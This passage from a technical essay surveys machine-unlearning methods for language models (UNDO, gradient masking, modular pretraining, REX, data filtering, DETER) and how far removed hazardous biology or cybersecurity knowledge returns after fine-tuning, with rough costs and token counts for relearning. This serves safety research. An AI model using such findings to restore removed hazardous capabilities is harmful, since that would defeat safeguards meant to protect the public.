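Training a student from random weights takes about as much computation as training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues designed a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N.

N is a set of random numbers like the starting weights of an ordinary training run, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β scales this noise. If α is 0, the student is a copy of the unlearned model, and if α and β are both 1, it is a new random network. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its old value and gains 6 percent of a random number, so the formula mostly shrinks the weights. Shrinking them without adding noise also worked, and α mattered much more than β.

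The student then copies the unlearned model until it regains 95 percent of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once. To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues calculate

robustness = (P(UNDO) − P(unlearned)) / (P(filtered) − P(unlearned)),

where P is performance on the removed skill after relearning. Suppose the unlearned model relearns to 80 percent, the filtered model to 30 percent and the UNDO model to 40 percent. Robustness is then (40 − 80)/(30 − 80), or 0.8, which means that UNDO has closed four-fifths of the gap.

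A larger α made the student more robust but meant more training to repair it. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with the amount of repair training, and even an α of 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

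The saving in compute may be smaller, because this comparison counts training steps. An ordinary step takes about as much compute as running the model three times, and a distillation step also runs the teacher once. Including the teacher would raise the figure to between 80 and 107 percent.

Students with a larger α also trained for longer, which might by itself have slowed their relearning. But the earlier student that kept all its old weights also went through distillation and still relearned quickly, so longer distillation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

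The results were more modest when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a commercial model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, after it had unlearned hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge. With an α of 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but the models scored an average of 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that too little distillation caused the lower scores, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training. They had no Gemma trained without the hazardous material for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether relearning had become as slow as first learning.

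### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, controlled where the knowledge went in the first place. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In every layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. Training followed three rules:

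- Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles could change any weight.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They call the method selective gradient masking because it masks the gradients for all the other weights whenever the model trains on biology.

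For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They applied RMU to a model trained on the unfiltered data. All four models then trained on an equal mix of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had. The table counts only the biology tokens.

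| Model | Biology tokens needed | Savings against strict filter | Savings against weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0.08 | 0 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 0 | −0.08 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 0 | −0.08 |

Models had a large head start in relearning biology after RMU but none after selective gradient masking. To catch up, the filtered models needed roughly two-thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained (about 137 million), so for these small models, catching up was close to learning the subject from the beginning.

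Neither filter gives a perfect control. The strict filter removed related subjects that the other models kept, so its model had more to learn. The weak filter left plenty of biology in articles about medicine and other subjects, which gave its model a head start. For RMU, the choice of filter hardly matters, since savings are about 0.85 with either one.

Weaker general ability could itself slow relearning. This matters more for selective gradient masking, which also made the model slightly worse at general text, by as much as a 5 percent cut in training compute would. To check for this effect, Shilov and colleagues compared the model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later part of relearning, it progressed at the same rate as the weakly filtered model. It therefore seems to have relearned about as slowly as a model that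 had never seen the biology articles, although it had trained on all of them. Exposure to the material evidently gives no lasting advantage if the weights that learned from it are removed.

The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have made it. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, the unlabeled Spanish text also changed mainly those weights.

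In a later, larger study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave each restricted subject its own small module beside the main network. Deleting a module removes its subject from the model, so a single training run can produce several versions. In their test, one run produced five versions at about a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

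Roland and colleagues compared this approach with filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, models trained either way performed similarly on the removed subjects, both before and after brief relearning. In an 800-million-weight model that had unlearned the same subjects by MaxEnt, relearning mostly reversed the loss. But the relearning used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more relearning would partly restore even filtered models. They also trained the models with 2 billion weights or more only once.

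Roland and colleagues could also restore the knowledge. As they raised a module's contribution from zero to full strength, performance on its subject rose to the level of an ordinary model, while general performance stayed the same. This is good evidence that the module held knowledge the rest of the network lacked. It doesn't show that the module held a partial trace, because restoring the module brought back the complete subject rather than just making the subject faster to learn.

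### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both methods require training a model from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move knowledge into a removable part of the model after training. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

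Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts, while training on general text teaches the old experts to work without the new ones. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model. They tested REX on three models, the largest with about 35 billion weights. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

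| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the experts were in place during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards. Accuracy stayed low because the experts had absorbed much of what the model would otherwise have regained. That helps a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before releasing it. But anyone who downloads the released model gets it without those experts, so the row above better shows what further training would do.

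In that row, half to two-thirds of the lost accuracy returned, even though the researchers had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data. Deleting the experts had not removed all the traces. It lowered accuracy by only 9 to 20 points, and RMU accounted for most of the remaining fall.

The first two models returned almost exactly to the accuracy they had before RMU. Fine-tuning seems to have reversed the effect of RMU without restoring the knowledge lost when the experts were deleted. This would mean that RMU blocked access to knowledge, while deleting the experts removed some. Gemma 4 recovered less, as did all three models on cybersecurity, so the pattern isn't general.

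Part of the recovery may come from relearning test-taking tricks rather than biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right. A model that relearned such tricks could score well above 30 percent without recovering any facts, though it would need more than the longest-answer trick to reach 63 percent.

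REX includes a comparison that most unlearning studies lack. In Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues also deleted the same number of original experts at random, and accuracy on the biology questions fell only from 79.4 to 78.9 percent. Deleting the chosen experts lowered it to 64.3 percent. General knowledge was almost the same in both cases, so the loss came from what the chosen experts contained, not from how many were deleted.

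### Never teaching it

The surest way to leave no trace is to keep the material out of training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology in models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter a small language model then checked some of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

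The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on related scientific text. Models whose defenses were added after training lost them more than ten times sooner. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid unlearning by Circuit Breakers but had no such effect on the filtered models. We should expect this difference if benign relearning draws on knowledge already in the weights, since the filtered models have none to draw on.

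The filtered models did well on questions they otherwise failed when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Like the malaria parasite, which can't make purines but uses those of its host, these models lack the facts but keep the general ability to read a text and draw on it.

The apparent advantage of filtering over unlearning depends on how thorough the filter is. Rathi and Radford compared RMU with three filters in models with 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as the subject to remove. One filter dropped whole documents. The second let the model read medical tokens without training it to predict them, and the third replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

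| Control | Control's tokens ÷ RMU model's tokens | Savings for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents removed | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Medical words left in but not predicted | 3 | 0.67 |
| Medical words replaced | 13 | 0.92 |

A document filter misses medical sentences in texts about other subjects, so a model trained on the filtered data has already learned some medicine. Replacing every medical word may remove too much, because the control must then learn vocabulary that the unlearned model is expected to keep. The true head start probably lies between 0.33 and 0.92.

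Teaching a model something it never learned can be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was only about 80 dollars even at three billion weights. They estimate that a relearning run on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would also cost less than 100 dollars.

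O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of their models' original training data, is not much in absolute terms. They argue that good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce. That is a reasonable argument for some subjects, but it concerns the availability of data rather than anything in the model.

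It is also unclear how this resistance changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller fraction of their original training to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger fraction. The studies also differed in training length, with Maiwald and colleagues giving every model the same number of tokens and Rathi and Radford giving larger models more.

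### Slower than first learning

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reported models that relearned medicine far more slowly than a control that had never studied it. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, as Rathi and Radford had done, and after every 50 steps of ordinary training they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The filtering kept the model from learning much medicine, and the extra steps pushed it further from learning any.

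At about one billion weights, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With the extra steps it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Savings against the filtered control are therefore about −19. Predictions of general text worsened very little, though predictions about biology worsened somewhat more than they did from filtering alone.

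A worse starting point doesn't explain the delay. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to the filtered model after training, which made it even worse at medical questions than the extra steps had, yet it caught up after only 0.15 million tokens. Gradient ascent spread throughout training must have changed the network in a way that is harder to reverse. By analogy with cells, these models have few leftovers to salvage, and something also slows their de novo route, as methotrexate does in a cell.

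This result means that slow relearning doesn't prove a trace is gone. A model could keep a trace and still relearn as slowly as the control if damage elsewhere slowed it by as much as the trace helped. Shilov and colleagues largely ruled this out by comparing models of equal general ability. It remains possible for UNDO because its students could stop training at 95 percent of their teacher's performance.

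It also supports a simpler explanation for much of the evidence, which is that deeper changes to a network last longer regardless of what they remove. Gradient ascent during training and RMU after training both acted on models that had learned little medicine, yet one change lasted about 14 times as long as the other. Differences in durability therefore don't have to come from differences in traces.

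However, depth alone does not explain all the results. Lee and colleagues' two students relearned at different speeds even though their outputs matched, and Shilov and colleagues' model had no advantage in relearning once the reserved weights were removed. These results are hard to explain unless the old weights contained something that sped up relearning.

It is harder to determine whether what remained was a set of leftover parts or an intact skill behind a block, because using new weights or deleting modules removes both. With UNDO, relearning slowed gradually as less of the old network remained, which looks more like salvage. But shrinking the weights would also gradually damage an intact skill, so the curve could look the same.

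## Where the comparison with biochemistry fails

Cells and networks differ in at least six ways that matter for the comparison. Most of these differences only make it less accurate, but some undermine a prediction based on it.

### Leftovers that nobody can count

A cell's hypoxanthine consists of separate, identical molecules, and a biochemist can measure how many there are. Traces in a network have no such units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representation, the simplest way to store knowledge in a network, with schemes that have no one-to-one match between computing elements and things. In a local representation, each thing has its own element. In large language models, many weights usually store a fact together, and each weight helps to store many facts.

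On this view, training keeps whatever weights improve the network's predictions without sorting them by skill, so a capability isn't a separate module. "Multiplication" is a name people give to some of the resulting behavior. The weights behind it also support addition and much else, so removing it properly means rearranging all of them, which takes an amount of compute closer to retraining than to a quick edit. Unlearning that uses much less compute can then only suppress the behavior, and further training reconnects it to machinery still in the network.

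The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the weights for different skills overlap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. The interpretability company Goodfire has a method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts, designed so that researchers can switch off many of them without changing the network's behavior. Parts like these could make traces easier to find, although a part that is simple to describe can still serve several skills. Shilov, Roland and their colleagues built removable modules, which show that training can also keep a subject fairly separate if developers plan for it from the start.

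Even one skill may leave several traces. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a network's behavior on a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In some pairs, neither circuit could account for the model's behavior on the other variant. The median overlap between circuits was 0.45 in these pairs and about 0.55 in the others, where 1 means identical connections.

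An unlearned model can still have a head start even if nobody can count its traces. The test of deleting a trace becomes harder, though, because the deletion will probably damage neighboring knowledge too. The comparison with cells predicted the return of withheld facts, but overlap explains it better than salvage does. Recycling one hypoxanthine molecule does not repair another, whereas in Hinton and Plaut's network, retraining some associations restored the rest because they shared weights.

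### One learning rule for both routes

Biologists can knock out salvage and leave de novo synthesis working because the two routes use different enzymes. In a network, gradient descent both reuses what remains of an unlearned capability and rebuilds what is missing. Apart from some running averages that many optimizers keep, earlier learning can affect a training step only through the current weights, so there is no counterpart to the salvage enzyme HGPRT that researchers could disable.

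Researchers can withhold data, which limits new learning, or change what the model learned earlier. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* changed the earlier learning, using 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. One copy of the model learned a fact. Another trained for the same number of steps on the same names and answers in the same kinds of sentence, but never saw the link between them. The facts swapped between these two conditions across runs, so each served as its own control. Both copies then trained on new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones. Every relearning run began with a fresh optimizer, so only the weights could carry over effects of the earlier training.

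Relearning a fact took about 18 percent fewer updates than learning a completely new one. The once-known facts still had somewhat better odds before relearning began, but the reduction in updates remained after the study adjusted for this.

Each molecule of IMP in a cell came from either salvage or de novo synthesis, even though the cell's supply is a mix of both. A relearned fact has no single origin, because one update to a network can draw on old weights and new data at once. We therefore can't conclude that the model salvaged 18 percent of each fact and learned the other 82 percent anew. Nor can we rely on predictions that sort capabilities into those a network salvages and those it learns again. The comparison still supports the prediction of a head start, which requires only a better starting point.

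### The same answer from different machinery

Salvage and de novo synthesis produce the same IMP molecule, but a relearned skill could give the same answers as before through a different internal mechanism. In the model that Lo and colleagues pruned, for example, other neurons came to represent place names.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tested whether the old mechanism returns. They used GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, and sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a coin to", which should end with "Tom". Earlier research had identified the circuit for this task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

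The researchers trained the model on sentences that ended with the repeated name instead of the correct one. Over five passes through the data, the correct name's score went from 3.55 points above the repeated name's to 11.06 points below it. Retraining on correct sentences restored the model's performance, and the original heads performed their earlier functions again, some more strongly than before. A circuit for greater-than comparisons also returned.

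However, the corrupting data had mostly changed how the existing heads behaved without dismantling the circuit. The study also lacks a control that never learned the task. The weights in the rest of the network might lead any model that has them to the same heads, whether or not it had used those heads before.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognize when a logical formula, such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", was true. Each bracketed clause stands for a concept, and the networks are simple enough that its pattern can be read directly from the first layer's weights. The researchers made the networks unlearn one clause and then retrained them for up to 60 passes through the data. One of their unlearning methods, the task vector, fine-tunes a copy of the model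 to strengthen a concept and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

| Unlearning method | Distance from original clause weights | Median passes to recover, training on the unlearned clause | Runs that recovered, training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

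A distance of 0 means the weights have the same pattern as before, and 1 means the patterns are unrelated. The distilled networks had developed a new encoding. When they trained on all the clauses together, including the missing one, none recovered it in time. Kodama and colleagues suggest that it is hard to add another clause to the new encoding.

To see how the other networks recovered, the researchers compared the direction in which retraining moved the weights with the direction in which unlearning had moved them:

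parallel fraction = ‖part of the retraining change along the unlearning direction‖ / ‖whole retraining change‖.

After task-vector unlearning, this fraction averaged between 0.97 and 1.00 for the unlearned clauses. For a clause of four variables, a random change would average about 0.42. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining reverses the unlearning rather than just perturbing the weights. They may be right, but the measure is a weak test, because a clause's weights within a neuron tend to be alike, and scaling them all up together would also give a fraction near 1. Clauses that the networks had not unlearned scored almost as high, between 0.91 and 1.00.

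Networks trained from different random starts often arrange the same skill differently. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of several small language models and looked for matching attention heads. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that copies of another model learned to interpret ambiguous words at about the same pace, but the key heads were in different layers.

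Some of this variety may be superficial. Bali and colleagues found much more agreement in the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two networks can learn the same features along different directions, so that a rotation makes them match.

This difference doesn't undermine any of the predictions, because none of them requires the old machinery to return. It could even help researchers. They need isotope labels to trace the origin of IMP, but the internal arrangement of a relearned skill may indicate where the skill came from. In larger language models, Xu and colleagues saw internal activity realign with the original after mild unlearning but not after harsh unlearning. To use the arrangement as a label, researchers would still need a never-trained control that shares as much of the network as possible.

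### Nothing in a network exists for salvage

Salvage enzymes evolved and are regulated by the cell, but no part of an ordinary network exists to recover lost skills. The closest equivalent in GPT-2-small is a group of backup heads, which take over when researchers switch off the name mover heads. These backup heads emerged from training to predict text, and nobody designed them as spares. Chhabra and colleagues also saw one backup head become an ordinary name mover when an undamaged model was fine-tuned on correct sentences, with its contribution to the right name rising from 0.4 to 1.8.

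Gradient descent has a rough counterpart to feedback inhibition. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the right token's score is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for that token. The gradient is −0.99 when p is 0.01, but only −0.1 when p is 0.9. If a trace quickly restores an answer, the error shrinks and little new learning follows, much as salvaged AMP slows de novo synthesis.

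Salvage can speed up when a drug blocks de novo synthesis, but a network has no mechanism that would make its traces more active because its retraining data left out a fact. Cells also salvage all the time, whereas a network's weights stay fixed until someone trains it. These differences don't affect the model's predictions, which depend on what unlearning leaves behind and not on whether those remnants serve a purpose. But we can't derive further predictions from the way cells regulate salvage.

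### When deletion requires a new feature

The comparison treats the original model as the control plus whatever the forget set added. Dolgova and colleagues prove that this can be false, because deleting even a tiny share of the training data can make retraining produce a feature the original model lacked.

The proof uses an invented dataset. Each example has two signs, z₁ and z₂, which are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a label y, which is also 1 or −1. The forget set is a fraction ε < 1/2 of the examples. The network's three inputs are a shortcut s and scaled versions of the two signs.

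| Group | Share of data | Label y | Shortcut s | Scaled signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 1 − ε | z₁z₂ | c·y | √ε·z₁ and √ε·z₂ |
| Forget set | ε | −z₁z₂ | c·y | √(1 − ε)·z₁ and √(1 − ε)·z₂ |

Here c is a positive constant, so the shortcut gives away the label in both groups. The product of the signs works like XOR, the logical rule that tests whether two inputs differ. It matches the label in the retain set and is always the reverse of the label in the forget set. To see how useful the product is overall, multiply it by the label, using the scaled signs, and average over the whole dataset:

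(1 − ε)·ε − ε·(1 − ε) = 0.

With ε at 0.01, the retain set contributes 0.0099 and the forget set −0.0099. These cancel, so only the shortcut helps the network predict the label. Without the forget set, the average is ε, so the product helps too.

The network computes

f = a·s + ½(u·z̃)² − ½(v·z̃)²,

where z̃ is the pair of scaled signs, and a, u and v are weights. The difference between the squares can represent the product of the signs. The squared terms start slowly but speed up as they grow, because the gradient for u is proportional to u itself, and likewise for v. The shortcut's weight gets no such boost.

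Dolgova and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as training continues without limit. The shortcut dominates when the model trains on the full dataset, and the strength of the XOR feature stays at exactly zero. If the model trains only on the retain set, the XOR feature emerges and the shortcut's strength becomes negligible by comparison.

They also prove that common unlearning methods can miss this change. Suppose that unlearning starts from the full model and trains on random labels for the forget set. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the XOR feature then approaches

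(1 − ε) / (2ε),

which is 49.5 when ε is 0.01, whereas retraining brings it to zero. Adding training on the retain set doesn't change this limit. Gradient ascent does eventually reach the same balance as retraining, but in some settings it takes almost as long as retraining from the start.

The example is contrived, because the forget set contradicts the rest of the data and the two groups cancel exactly. With ε at 0.01, the scaled signs are about ten times as large in the forget set as in the retain set, so the few deleted examples have substantial influence. Still, something similar happened in real image classifiers. When Dolgova and colleagues retrained them without the forget set, some of the original features disappeared and others emerged, in comparable amounts.

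In the invented dataset, a retrained model would eventually get the forget set wrong, because it relies on the XOR rule, which is reversed there. The original model gets those examples right by using a shortcut that is just as reliable in the retain set. The forget set influenced the original model by keeping the XOR feature from developing, and the absence of a feature has no counterpart among the leftover molecules that salvage reuses.

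In at least some cases, this difference makes it wrong to predict that removing every trace of a capability from an unlearned model will make it relearn as slowly as the control. The control may have features of its own that change how fast it learns, and removing traces from the unlearned model can't add those features.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) also offers some support. It mixed the weights of unlearned and retrained models in different proportions. With most methods, measures of forgetting didn't change smoothly as the mix changed, even when the two models performed about equally well. The study infers that the two models work by different mechanisms. However, Bali and colleagues point out that reordering a layer's neurons needn't change what a network does. Two models with the same mechanism but differently ordered neurons could therefore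 also produce bad mixtures.

### ATP and training tokens

Salvage and de novo synthesis each use a fixed amount of ATP per IMP molecule, however many the cell has already made. The amount of training needed to relearn a skill, however, depends on the optimizer, the target accuracy and the control.

The time of measurement also matters. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, the once-known facts had their largest lead in probability after about two updates and almost no lead after 16 updates.

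ATP use also adds up in a way that training doesn't. Making two IMP molecules takes twice as much ATP as making one, but training a network on one fact may teach it part of another, so the amount of training needed for a single fact isn't well defined. This rules out numerical predictions, but not predictions about which model should recover faster.

### A deleted file and a lost memory

Two other analogies are alternatives to the biochemical one. One is deleting a computer file, which usually removes only the file's entry in the disk's index. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and recovery software can read them back.

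This describes a blocked capability better than salvage does. It predicts that the knowledge will return complete, without anyone supplying it again, and that repairing the index will bring many items back at once. It fits well with Yoon and colleagues' finding that the names of fictional authors reappeared when the model was given the start of each answer.

*The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) takes a similar view of ordinary forgetting. The researchers trained an image classifier on ten tasks in turn, then replaced the final layer and trained only the new one. This restored much of the lost accuracy, even on tasks from many steps earlier. They call the original loss "accessibility collapse" because the network had kept its representations but the old final layer could no longer use them.

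*Erased, but Not Gone* used the same kind of test on unlearning. A simple classifier that read the original network's activations recognized the class chosen for unlearning 98.2 percent of the time. The study reports that the class was no longer separable in this way after retraining without it, and that a low score at the output doesn't mean that unlearning has removed this separability.

But a new final layer learns from labeled examples, so it can also learn something new, as it did in Dehghani and colleagues' never-trained controls. A successful test of this kind therefore doesn't prove that the capability remained in the model after unlearning.

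Comparing a capability to a file works badly for partial loss, because the surviving half of a partly overwritten file doesn't make the other half quicker to write again. Salvage is a better comparison when earlier learning saves only part of the training, as with the speech networks that relearned German.

Human amnesia fits some results that the other comparisons don't predict. Damage to the medial temporal lobes, which help form memories, can erase recent memories while sparing older ones. If the patient improves, much of what was lost may return without being retaught. Unlearned answers likewise return after training on unrelated text. Deeb and Roger also found that knowledge from a model's original training was easier to recover than most of the birthdays it had learned later, and the salvage model gives no reason to expect the order of learning to matter.

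Amnesia is a poor match for unlearning in other ways. Patients with amnesia often have trouble forming new memories, whereas most unlearned models learn new material readily. Unlike networks, patients can also improve with time alone. And since a missing memory may be either inaccessible or gone, the comparison fits almost any result and predicts little.

Glarou and Jaggi's model relearned medicine more slowly than a model that had never been taught it. Comparing unlearning to deleting a file or to amnesia gives no reason to expect this. The comparison with cells at least allows for a slower de novo route.
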